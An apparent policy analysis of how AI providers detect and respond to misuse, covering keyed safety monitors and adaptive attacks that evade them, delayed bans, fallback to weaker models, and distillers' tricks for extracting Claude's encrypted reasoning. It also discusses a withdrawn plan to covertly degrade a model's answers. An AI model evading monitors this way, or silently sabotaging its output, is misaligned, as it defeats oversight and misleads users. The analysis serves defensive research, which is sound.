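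| Monitor | Secret key | Missed, ordinary attack | Missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Yes | 68% | 37% |

Against the adaptive attack, every monitor without a key missed at least 79% of harmful answers. The keyed monitor missed 37% on average, ranging from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Practising on four keys at once didn't seem to help the attacker. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got past all four detectors, and 6 of those 16 got past a fifth, though these numbers are too small to be sure.

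However, the ordinary attack worked better against activation watermarking than the adaptive one. A sensible attacker would therefore use the ordinary attack, and the monitor would miss about 68% of the harmful answers. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different sets of prompts. But if we take the worse result for each monitor, the key lowers the miss rate from between 88% and 93% to 68%, a smaller gain than the headline result suggests.

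The adaptive tests also used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Aremu and colleagues tested models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters, but not against adaptive attacks. All of these models are small by commercial standards. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about four hours on a single graphics processor, so a provider could replace a leaked key cheaply, but doing this for a leading commercial model would cost far more. Fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse at some tasks, by 2.2 percentage points on a coding test. A 1% false positive rate is also high for traffic in which abuse is rare.

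#### What happens if the attacker sees the result

All of these results assume that the attacker never finds out whether the monitor flagged an answer. Suppose that each new adaptive prompt has a 37% chance of getting past the monitor, independently of the others. An attacker who sends five has less than a 1% chance of getting them all past it (0.37⁵ ≈ 0.7%), and cannot tell which ones it flagged.

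If the provider visibly blocks every answer it flags, the same attacker needs fewer than three attempts on average to find a prompt that works, and can then reuse it. The attacker can do this without learning the secret key. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the deployed detector in this way.

A keyed monitor therefore suits cases in which the provider can allow the answer and investigate afterwards. It helps much less with requests about pathogens, which the provider has to refuse immediately. If the provider closes the account later, the attacker also learns something from that, but can't easily connect the closure to one prompt.

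### When secrecy makes the defender less accurate

Secrecy can also backfire on the defender, because honest people adapt to rules too. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mainly through the example of a bank that decides which loan applicants to approve. Applicants can improve their figures a little, with some effort or expense, without becoming more likely to repay. A careful bank expects this and chooses a rule that still works when everyone knows it and games it. Ghalme and colleagues ask what happens if the bank then keeps that rule secret.

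Let *f* be the bank's rule and *g* the applicants' best guess at it, which they form from the results of people they know. Write err(*f*, *g*) for the share of applicants whom the bank judges wrongly when it uses *f* but the applicants adjust their figures to *g*. Then

price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

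For example, suppose that everyone with a true score of 600 or more will repay, and that applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points. The bank sets its bar at 650. If it publishes the bar, every good applicant can reach it and no bad applicant can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the bar secret, applicants might guess that it is 640. People with scores between 600 and 639 then raise them to 640 and stop, and people between 640 and 649 think that they have already passed. Because the guess was ten points too low, the bank rejects every good applicant with a true score between 600 and 649.

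Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. They prove that this set can be large even when the guess is nearly right, because applicants gather just where they think the bar is. In their experiments, which used artificial data and a large set of real loan requests, the price of opacity could be substantial, and secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits them with first showing that the price can be positive. It can also be negative, since wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the bank's own errors, so publishing is not always better.

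How far this applies to an AI API depends on whether a rule still works once people know about it. The bank had already chosen one that does. Requiring identity verification also works when people know about it, because abusers still have to pass the check and honest customers can prepare their documents. The Claude Code marker did not, because anyone who knew about it could avoid it. A provider also wants honest customers to adapt and abusers not to. It can publish what a security company should do to avoid being falsely flagged, such as attaching a safety identifier for each of its users, and keep secret the signals that work only because abusers don't know them.

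### The loss of outside testing

Aremu and colleagues follow the rule, from earlier research on attacks against classifiers, that a fair test of a defence needs attackers who know how it works. A company that hides its method from everyone else can run that test only with its own staff. Either Anthropic's staff missed the flaws in Claude Code's marker, or the company released it anyway. Thereallo's first post about the marker explained how to get around it and which honest users it would catch. A few outside reviewers could have told Anthropic the same before the release.

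Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a detector is fair. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, warning that a provider could use hidden detectors to enforce rules that users might contest.

A key makes outside testing easier to arrange. The provider can give testers the complete monitor with a different key, let them attack it as hard as they like, and apply what it learns to the monitor in use. It can't do this with a secret list of domains, because testers who see the real list know the secret, and testing with a made-up list wouldn't show which users the real list wrongly flags.

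## When does delayed enforcement beat an immediate block?

Delayed enforcement means acting on a detection hours, days or weeks later, so that the abuser cannot easily tell what triggered the response. The abuse continues in the meantime, but the delay is worthwhile if it keeps the detector working long enough to make up for the extra abuse, or if the defender can undo the abuse later. Instagram could undo some of it, and an experiment there provides the best evidence on delay.

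### The Instagram experiment

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five businesses that sold popularity on Instagram. Customers gave these services their passwords, and the services ran their accounts by imitating Instagram's mobile app. Instalex, Instazood and Boostgram made each customer's account follow strangers and like their photos, in the hope that some would do the same in return. In tests, 10% to 16% of follows led to a follow back. Hublaagram and Followersgratis instead made their customers' accounts follow and like one another.

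The researchers left Followersgratis out of the experiment because Instagram's existing defences contained it. They treated Instalex and Instazood, two franchises of the same company, as one service because they could not tell their traffic apart. The remaining businesses had substantial revenue at risk. Hublaagram had about a million customers over 90 days and earned an estimated $890,000 a month, nearly all of it from likes. Boostgram earned about $300,000 a month from some 3,000 customers who paid $99 each.

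To learn how to recognise the services, the researchers signed up more than 150 accounts of their own and recorded what happened to them. Instagram did not want to close customers' accounts, because customers also used them in ordinary ways, so it acted only on activity above a daily limit per account. The researchers set this limit separately for each network (a block of internet addresses under one organisation's control) that the services used. On networks that also carried ordinary users, they set it at the 99th percentile of legitimate activity, so at most 1% of legitimate accounts would exceed it. On networks that carried only the services' traffic, they used the 25th percentile of that traffic, because no ordinary users would be affected. They then froze the limits so the services could not shift them by changing their own behaviour.

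Instagram had two possible responses to activity above the limit. A synchronous block refused the action when the service tried it. Delayed removal let a follow go through and deleted it a day later. Instagram could not delay the removal of likes, so it could only block them.

#### What the services noticed

The first stage lasted six weeks. The researchers divided Instagram accounts into ten equal bins and used one for blocks, one for delayed removal and one as a control, so the experiment affected at most 20% of each service's customers.

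When Instagram blocked follows, the services immediately cut each account's follows to below the limit, then kept probing to find it. The speed suggested that this reaction was automated, and the researchers found published code for one of the services that checks for blocks. When Instagram instead removed follows after a delay, none of the services reacted during the six weeks. Both methods eliminated the follows above the limit, but only the blocks gave the services feedback they could use to adapt.

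When Instagram blocked likes, the reaction was slower. Only Hublaagram responded, and it took three weeks, perhaps because it first had to write code to detect the blocking. It then found the limit and kept its likes under it.

The services might have missed the removals because only a tenth of their customers were affected. The researchers therefore ran a two-week second stage on 90% of accounts, with the other 10% as a control. In the first week they used delayed removal, and again the services did nothing. In the second week they switched the same accounts to blocks, and the services cut their follows back to the limit.

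#### The months that followed

Instagram continued the second stage for months, blocking likes but removing follows after a delay. Every service eventually moved its likes to other networks, and one spread its traffic over many proxies. The limits didn't apply on those networks, so the blocks had left Instagram unable to stop those likes. Meanwhile, Instalex and Instazood moved their follows back to the network where Instagram was removing them.

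However, blocking also made one service in the study stop selling, which delayed removal never did. After a few months, Hublaagram could not reliably supply likes that weren't blocked, so it marked everything it sold as "out of stock" and stopped taking payments.

DeKoven and colleagues conclude that a response lasts longest when it doesn't visibly damage the abuser's business. One reason is that customers complained loudly to the services about some of the interventions, which warned the services and gave them a motive to adapt. But a service that doesn't notice the response keeps making money. Delay suited Instagram because it mainly wanted to protect its other users from fake activity, and deleting the follows did that whether or not the services made money.

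The experiment also tested delayed removal on follows, where the services were least likely to look for it. Hublaagram earned its money from likes, which Instagram could not remove late. For the services that followed strangers, a follow had largely served its purpose within a day, since the stranger had already received the notification and perhaps followed back. These services even offered to unfollow people automatically afterwards. They may have failed to notice the removals partly because they were harmed so little by them.

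### Ban waves in online games

Game companies delay enforcement against opponents who care a great deal about the result. In a ban wave, a company closes many detected accounts at once. Riot Games, which publishes the shooting game Valorant, gives the fullest explanation for waiting. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez writes that Riot's anti-cheat software often detects cheaters immediately. If Riot also banned them immediately, the cheat's developer could test new versions until one avoided a ban. Chavez writes that the delay "keeps our detection methods valid for longer".

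The delays are short. Koskinas reports in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* that the median Valorant cheater in 2024 completed six games before being banned. Writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, he had also reported that new anti-cheat software in League of Legends, another Riot game, cut the average from more than 45 games to fewer than ten. Most of the remaining delay was deliberate because, in his account, faster bans prompt cheat developers to release updates sooner, and Riot then has to detect the new versions.

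Other ban waves have less to do with secrecy. Blizzard, the publisher of World of Warcraft, announces in *Actions Taken to Address Exploitative Gameplay* that it closed or suspended more than 74,000 accounts in a month, including a large batch on the day of the post. It says many of these bans were delayed mainly because it had to prove that no human was at the keyboard, which its staff sometimes have to do by hand. It also concedes that organised bot operators treat bans as "simply a cost of doing business". One player asked in reply why anyone whose bot earns a profit in the weeks between waves would stop.

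Bot operators come back after a ban wave. Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2* quotes World of Warcraft's developers as saying that players may see more bots after a wave, because the operators are all starting again with new accounts. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* reports that Jagex, the publisher of RuneScape, banned 1.5 million bots in 2011, which it estimated were 98% of the game's bots. Operators had been creating between 100,000 and 200,000 bot accounts a day, so at that pace they could have replaced all the banned accounts in one to two weeks. Jagex introduced new technical defences on the same day, which might have slowed the operators down.

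#### Has anyone measured the effect?

None of these publishers compares delayed bans with immediate ones. The closest independent measurement is in *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024). Cheat shops often have a status page showing which cheats currently work, and the researchers followed nine shops for 37 days. Valorant cheats were available 50% of the time on average, the lowest of 11 games, compared with 70% for Fortnite and 86% for Counter-Strike 2.

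That is consistent with Riot's claim that delay helps, but it is weak evidence for it. Valorant also had the technically strongest anti-cheat software of the 11 games, and cheats tended to be less available for games with stronger software (a correlation of −0.77), so delay may have contributed a lot or nothing.

In the same data, sellers took two to seven days to restore five cheats that went offline after an update to a game called The Finals. Riot's experience over one winter holiday shows that delayed bans don't keep a detector working indefinitely. While its staff were away and could not release new detections, the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater rose sharply, briefly reaching 10% in Brazil. It fell below 1% worldwide after they returned.

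#### What the wait costs

Honest players lose games to cheaters whom Riot has detected but not yet banned. Once Riot bans the cheater, it gives back the ranking points those players lost. It doesn't take points from players who won because a cheater happened to be on their team.

A predictable ban can also make the remaining abuse worse. Koskinas describes "ragehacking", in which cheaters who know that a ban is coming cheat as blatantly as they can in the few games they have left. Waiting may even create new cheaters. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) reports that players take up cheating after they see it or suffer from it. In the game it covers, the company banned cheaters an average of four days after their kill patterns became abnormal. Misuse of AI models could spread in a similar way if users share a jailbreak or recommend a relay while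 the provider waits to act.

### An answer cannot be recalled

For AI, it matters whether a delayed action can still undo the abuse. Instagram's did, because it removed each follow after a delay. Riot's delayed bans stop future cheating but leave past games as they were, and Riot had to build a separate system to repair some of the damage.

An AI provider can postpone a ban, but it can't take back its answers the way Instagram can delete a follow, because the customer keeps them. The provider can perhaps reverse some side effects, for example by refunding a company whose stolen API key ran up a bill. For the answers themselves, it can only delay the ban, as game companies do, and the Instagram result is not evidence that this works. Such a delay helps only if it reduces the total amount of abuse.

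### How long a delay is worthwhile?

Suppose a provider has a detector that recognises an operator's accounts, and that the operator abuses the model whenever it has access.

If the provider blocks openly, the operator needs 10 days to find a way around the detector, and the provider then needs 20 days to build a new one. The abuse therefore runs unchecked for 20 days out of every 30, or 67% of the time.

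If the provider keeps the detector secret and bans the operator seven days after detection, and the operator needs three days to get new accounts, the abuse runs for seven days out of every ten, or 70% of the time. This is slightly worse than blocking openly. If the provider bans after two days instead, the abuse runs for two days out of every five, or 40% of the time.

In general,

open block: share of time = *b* ÷ (*l* + *b*)

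delayed ban: share of time = *d* ÷ (*d* + *r*)

where *l* is how long the openly used detector lasts, *b* is how long the provider takes to build a replacement, *d* is the delay before a ban and *r* is how long the operator takes to return. The delayed ban is better when

*d* < *r* × *b* ÷ *l*

With these numbers, the longest delay that could help is about six days (3 × 20 ÷ 10), and a shorter delay is better as long as the detector stays secret.

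The example rests on several assumptions:

- The operator works at a constant rate.
- The secret detector recognises new accounts as soon as the abuse starts and misses none of them.
- The operator never works out how the secret detector works, however many bans it sees.
- The provider starts building a new detector only after the old one fails.
- Neither detector flags honest customers.

Some of these assumptions matter a great deal. The table shows how much abuse occurs when one assumption changes at a time, as a share of the abuse that would occur with no enforcement.

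| Change to the example | Open block | Ban after two days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 40% |
| The operator returns in two hours instead of three days | 67% | 96% |
| The operator works out the secret detector after 25 days | 67% | 67% |
| The operator doubles its pace because it expects a ban | 67% | 80% |
| The provider builds a new detector in five days instead of 20 | 33% | 40% |

In the third row, the secret detector fails after 25 days and the provider again needs 20 days to replace it. By then the operator has been through five bans. So a detector with a two-day delay has to survive more than five rounds of bans before its secrecy has any benefit. An operator can learn a lot from five results if it varies one thing at a time, as in the earlier search for a hidden limit, and a shorter delay lets it test more often.

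The fourth row describes the AI version of ragehacking. An operator copying a model's outputs can send its requests twice as fast if it expects to lose the accounts in two days. A provider can counter this with a rate limit, but that would somewhat inconvenience honest customers with heavy workloads.

The last row favours blocking, because a provider that can replace its detectors quickly has less reason to protect each one. Delay is most useful when detectors are expensive to build. DeKoven and colleagues make the same point about Instagram, where blocks could prompt abusers to adapt before a company had recovered the cost of an accurate classifier.

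### Waiting to find the other accounts

The second row of the table is probably the most realistic for relays. Anthropic writes in its February 2026 report on distillation that when it bans one account in a relay network, another takes its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Closing one of them hardly interrupts the relay, because it can send the next request through any of the others.

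Closing all 20,000 accounts at once would force the relay to rebuild, which gives providers a reason to wait apart from hiding the detector. They first need to know which accounts belong together and, ideally, who is behind them, which security specialists call attribution.

Some of the evidence needed for attribution comes only from accounts that are still running. Anthropic linked three distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories by comparing network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same people on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one campaign, but their metadata matched the public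 profiles of its senior staff.

Banning the first suspicious account would have cut off evidence from that account and warned the people running the others. The provider would also have acted before it could show that a laboratory was responsible, which matters if it wants to tell governments or other AI companies whom to look for.

MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three, at more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic detected it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore follow the operation from data collection to model launch and check the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. It also saw how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model after its release.

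Anthropic doesn't say whether it delayed bans to keep watching, or how many of the 13 million exchanges came after it noticed the campaign. So the case shows what a provider can learn from a live operation, but not that Anthropic chose to wait or that waiting was worthwhile. Every answer MiniMax received while the campaign continued was potential training data. A provider could limit that harm by giving suspects worse answers or decoys while it watches, though an operator may notice those too.

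### How many requests does the harm take?

A provider can safely wait only if the abuser still needs more from the model. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* estimates how many requests different harms would take, which can help a provider judge this. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote it when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current models.

For biological weapons, it assumes that a small group without top experts would need hours of advice from a model, which means at least hundreds of requests and possibly thousands. It proposes that software pick out the most suspicious requests for human experts to review. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the provider bans the customer permanently and reports them to the FBI. Customers would have to submit something like a passport before getting access, so a banned customer would find it hard to get a new account.

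Such a monitor can miss most individual requests and still catch the customer. Suppose it flags each dangerous request with a probability of only 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of *n* requests is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 100 requests this is 99.4%, the figure Redwood gives. The same formula gives 79% for 30 requests, 40% for ten and 5% for one. Redwood acknowledges in a footnote that between one and 30 requests might be enough if a model occasionally gives an exceptionally good answer, such as a strong overall plan. It thinks this probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but says its proposal may depend on that assumption. Models have improved a great deal since then, which makes it more plausible that so few requests would be enough.

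Assuming that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught is also optimistic, because a prompt style that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again. Redwood proposes combining several different monitoring models, which are harder to fool all at once, and banning people who are caught trying to fool them.

#### Requests and hours

A harm that takes many requests may still happen quickly. If a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each request, it raises its first flag at the 20th request on average. If the abuser needs 100 requests, reviewers have until the remaining 80 are sent to intervene. That takes eight hours if a person sends ten requests an hour, but 80 seconds if a program sends one a second. Redwood suggests pausing customers who have many requests awaiting review, which prevents further harm but also alerts them that something is wrong.

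For cybercrime, Redwood Research argues that AI mainly makes hacking cheaper, so a provider that wants to keep total damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests. That limit would leave the provider plenty of time to investigate before acting.

There may be very little time to protect a particular victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an intruder who, using Claude, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A ban after two days would have come too late for these victims, even if a policy of two-day delays reduced cybercrime overall.

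#### Refusing now and banning later

The provider can refuse a dangerous request immediately and still wait before closing the account. Redwood Research's proposal allows for this with two thresholds. For example, the provider might refuse the most suspicious 2% of requests but send only the top 0.2% to human reviewers. Redwood concedes that refusals let people experiment, so the provider would also have to watch for customers who keep rewording the same request. But a refusal at the wider threshold doesn't reveal whether anyone is reviewing the account, or which of its other activities they have connected to the request.

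This split suits requests about pathogens or a live break-in, where the next answer could do serious harm. The provider can wait longer with distillation, because one answer out of 13 million is worth almost nothing to the laboratory that collects it. It can let individual answers through for a few days while it looks for the rest of the accounts, provided it then closes them all together and the operator cannot replace them the same afternoon.

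## What can be done to a suspected client short of a ban?

A defender that suspects a client, but isn't sure or wants to keep watching, can make the service slower, harder to use or less useful for that client. Some of these responses make it immediately obvious to the client's operator that the defender has noticed something. Others are harder to spot but tend to do more harm to honest users suspected by mistake.

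### How websites slow and mislead bots

A client that exceeds a rate limit usually gets an error that says so, which lets its operator find the limit by testing. A wrongly suspected customer has to wait, which is a small nuisance for someone checking one fare but a serious one for a company whose software needs to check thousands. Limits on each network address also miss bots that spread their requests across many addresses. *Scraping airlines bots* (Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, 2021) describes one group of bots in which 88% of the addresses never sent more than one request in a day.

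Challenges come in two common forms. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that people should find easier than programs do. A JavaScript challenge makes the visitor's browser run a small program and return the result, which simple scripts cannot do. Whoever runs the client can always tell that it has been challenged. Most honest visitors lose a few seconds, but people who have poor eyesight or turn off JavaScript may not get in at all. The most advanced bots run the page's code and imitate mouse movements.

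A tarpit answers the client extremely slowly, so that a bot wastes time waiting. The bot's operator may blame an overloaded server for a while. An honest visitor slowed by mistake will also think the site is broken, and so has no reason to ask for a review.

A site can place decoy pages behind links that people can't see but a crawler (a bot that follows links) will open. A bot can avoid these pages by ignoring invisible links. The decoys barely affect ordinary visitors, although a careless design can trap the software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

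Serving false data is the hardest countermeasure for a client to notice, because the client gets what looks like a normal answer. It is also the riskiest for an honest user, who may act on the false data.

### False prices for airline scrapers

Chiapponi and colleagues tested giving bots false data, working with a company that runs booking sites for several dozen airlines. Unauthorised travel agencies send bots to these sites to collect fares. Each query makes the booking system calculate a fare, which is expensive, and none of the bots' queries leads directly to a sale. One airline received about a million requests a day, and its anti-bot service blocked nearly 40% of them.

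Blocking had not solved the problem. When the service blocked one type of bot, its traffic disappeared, but the operators could modify their bots within minutes. The same thing happened when a bot received prices far from the real ones, so the operators were evidently checking their data. The researchers therefore built a honeypot, a decoy system for luring and studying attackers, which copied the airline's booking pages and could change the fares slightly.

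The first trial, in December 2019, failed before the honeypot had changed any prices. The researchers diverted 10% of one bot's traffic to it and planned to return correct fares for three days. After 23 hours, the bot's traffic fell sharply on both the real site and the honeypot. A day later they raised the share to 50%, and half an hour after that the traffic stopped.

The researchers found a possible reason in the logs. Many of the bot's requests carried a fare category that didn't match the route. The real site would have replied that no flights were available, but the honeypot returned a fare. The operator seems to have been checking whether requests that should fail did fail. This is a hypothesis, because the researchers had few records of what the bot sent before the trial. In a three-hour test some days earlier, though, the mismatched requests had started only after about two hours.

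For the second trial, the researchers fixed the flaw and chose a bot with a regular pattern of 300 to 500 requests in the same 40 minutes each day. They diverted all of its traffic to the honeypot from 7 January to 2 March 2020. After three days of correct fares, the honeypot added 5% to the fare in a random 10% of its answers. The bot's pattern did not change during 53 days of altered fares, far longer than the 14 days the researchers had set as their measure of success. The bot disappeared on 3 March, the day after the airline's home country introduced its first major COVID-19 travel restrictions.

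The deception worked, but it was very small. Of the 22,991 answers, only about 2,200 were wrong, and the average fare was off by half a percent. That would hardly harm a business that resells price information. Larger errors would, but operators had noticed those within minutes. The honeypot also saved little computing because it needed the real fares before it could alter them, although the researchers expected that it could use stored prices instead.

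The clearer gain was information about the operator. Because the bot kept running, the researchers could see the same addresses return, and they estimated that the operator had tens of thousands of them, far fewer than the tens of millions advertised by the services that rent out such addresses.

If the system had mistaken a traveller for this bot, the traveller might have seen an inflated fare and would then have got an error message when trying to book. The researchers never found that error in the site's logs, but they had deliberately picked bots that were easy to tell apart from people.

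### Slower answers and weaker models

CAPTCHAs don't work for an AI API because no person is at the screen to solve them. The nearest equivalent is an identity check. A provider can still slow a suspected client down. When OpenAI holds back an answer from one of its GPT-5.6 models for an extra safety check, users of its coding agent Codex see a notice that the check can take time. An account that sends many risky-looking requests about hacking or biology may face these checks on everything it asks of the larger GPT-5.6 models, including unrelated work. The extra checks end after a period without further risky activity. Users may get the option to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model without these checks, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently as part of this control.

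OpenAI had reason to make that promise. Its *Trusted access for cyber* describes automated monitors that watched for suspicious hacking activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model released in early 2026. Codex sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying user complained that Codex became slower one afternoon in February and "got very different feeling". The user switched on the program's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. According to the post, the rerouting later returned, even after the user had verified their identity.

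In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another annoyed user reposted what appears to be a company statement. According to the statement, OpenAI planned to notify users when it rerouted them, so the rerouting had started before the notices were ready. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by late April Codex showed a notice, and the model's name appeared in the response logs. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model until the user gained trusted access or the restriction expired. By then, users had reported dozens of false positives.

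Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a similar arrangement. When a classifier detects a restricted subject in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model and the user sees which model answered. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and names the category that triggered the block, but developers can choose an automatic fallback instead. With its cybersecurity classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well at hacking as Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

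A visible fallback to a weaker model lets an operator see whether a client has been flagged, just as a block does. But it does much less harm to a wrongly flagged user, who can keep working, knows that the weaker model answered and can apply for wider access.

### The avian influenza case

One of the biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report gives some idea of what tiered access achieves. In May, the company found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu. The researcher planned to engineer viruses with mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and to airborne spread. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but could also help someone create one. The researcher was in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve and connected through rented servers in the United States. Anthropic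 does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

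This is Anthropic's own judgement, and nobody can check it against what the researcher would have managed alone. If it is right, the classifiers limited the help the researcher got but did not end the project. The limit also depends on the weakest available model staying weak, so a provider has to extend its classifiers to cheaper models as those improve. It also applies only to one company's models. In another of Anthropic's cases, the developer of a platform for life-science researchers set it up to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

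### Making answers less useful for distillation

Fallback also reduces what a distiller can collect, and the safeguards on Fable had already driven Zhipu to other models. Claude's reasoning is often the most valuable material for distillation, and Anthropic now shows every customer a summary of it instead of the raw text. This makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. The API also returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, as a "thinking block" that the customer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it.

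Chinese laboratories found ways around this. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning as ordinary text before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the encrypted reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into readable text.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one countermeasure. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that originally preceded it, and returns an error if any of them has changed. Distillers had been editing this context to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. On Fable 5.1 and several other models, the rule covers accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On some models, only the account that created a thinking block, or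 a linked account, can use it, so an operator cannot easily continue unfinished conversations from new accounts after a ban.

Honest developers may have to rewrite their programs, because many shorten old messages to save space or change the available tools partway through a conversation. They can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then produce many more tokens, which the developers pay for.

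However, this rule doesn't require Anthropic to decide who is suspicious, so it can't single out an honest customer by mistake. A distiller who gets the error learns nothing about how Anthropic detects campaigns, but can still train on Claude's final answers.

Distillation is a problem for other developers too. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to it since early 2025 and that Google published a report on it in 2026. OpenAI introduced rerouting in Codex to keep its strongest hacking abilities away from suspected attackers, not to prevent distillation.

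### Can silent degradation be justified?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a hidden safeguard for requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Claude would still answer, but Anthropic would limit the quality by changing the prompt, by pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or by using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully", which is hard to reconcile with deliberately making it less effective.

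Researchers and developers, including some AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, objected within hours. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as other kinds of flagged request do.

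There is a reasonable argument for not telling clients when their answers have been weakened, since a visible fallback shows a rival laboratory which requests to reword. Anthropic had also published the policy, even if it didn't tell users when it applied. Airlines don't tell scrapers which fares they have altered either.

But people act on a model's answers. An engineer who gets a deliberately poor design may spend weeks on it, or wrongly conclude that the whole approach doesn't work. After a refusal, the same engineer could ask someone else or appeal. The provider also loses the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. Users whom Anthropic never flagged can't be sure they weren't flagged, so they may suspect sabotage whenever they get a bad answer.

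Silent degradation can mislead honest people even when it targets distillation, which seems the best case for it because a program collects the answers and perhaps nobody reads them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. If Anthropic had secretly corrupted those answers, it would have misled people who didn't know they were using Claude. For a dangerous request about pathogens, a plain refusal withholds at least as much as a bad answer. Silent degradation is therefore hard to defend unless the provider is nearly certain that no honest person will rely on the result.

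#### Comparing accounts

An operator with several accounts can also expose it. The operator sends the same questions, with known answers, through a suspected account and a fresh one, and compares the scores. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a few questions aren't enough. If the normal model gets a share *p*₁ right and the degraded one *p*₂, the number of questions needed per account is roughly

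*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives the operator an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the normal model gets 80% right.

| Score of the degraded model | Questions per account | Time for both accounts' questions at Alibaba's peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 | 5 seconds |
| 75% | about 1,100 | 1 minute |
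| 79% | about 26,000 | 25 minutes |

As with the airline fares, a small degradation is harder to notice but does the operator less harm. An operator as large as Alibaba would soon detect even the smallest one here, because it could spread the questions over many accounts.

The provider can make the comparison harder. If it degrades every account it has linked to the operator, the operator needs an unlinked account for comparison. If it degrades all requests on a certain subject, as Anthropic planned to with Fable 5, both accounts give equally poor answers, and the operator must compare them with answers on another subject or from an earlier date. An honest customer with one account and no set of test questions has little chance of discovering the degradation.

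## Which behavioural fingerprints survive at an API?

To watch, slow or close all of one operator's accounts, a provider has to recognise the operator behind each new name and address. Bot-defence teams do this with behavioural fingerprints, combinations of patterns in a client's activity that identify its operator or software across accounts. Many of the fingerprints used on websites come from the visitor's browser, which a program calling an API doesn't have.

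### How a website recognises a returning client

The network address is the simplest signal and one of the easiest to change. Many scraping bots use residential proxy services. According to Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues in *BADPASS*, these services give bots addresses that belong to legitimate home users. A site that blocks one of these addresses may shut out a real household, while the bot switches to another.

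The encryption handshake is harder to disguise. Before a client can send an encrypted request, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The list depends on the software, so a Python script normally sends a different one from the Chrome browser. If a request is labelled as coming from Chrome but the handshake matches Python's, the label is probably false. However, the handshake identifies the type of software, not the person using it, and specialised tools can imitate a browser's handshake.

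A site can also run a script in the visitor's browser that reads details such as the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and graphics card. Each value is common, but the combination may be rare enough to pick out one machine. Some scripts also record mouse movements, clicks and typing, because simple bots don't move a mouse the way people do. These signals all come from the client, so a bot can falsify them.

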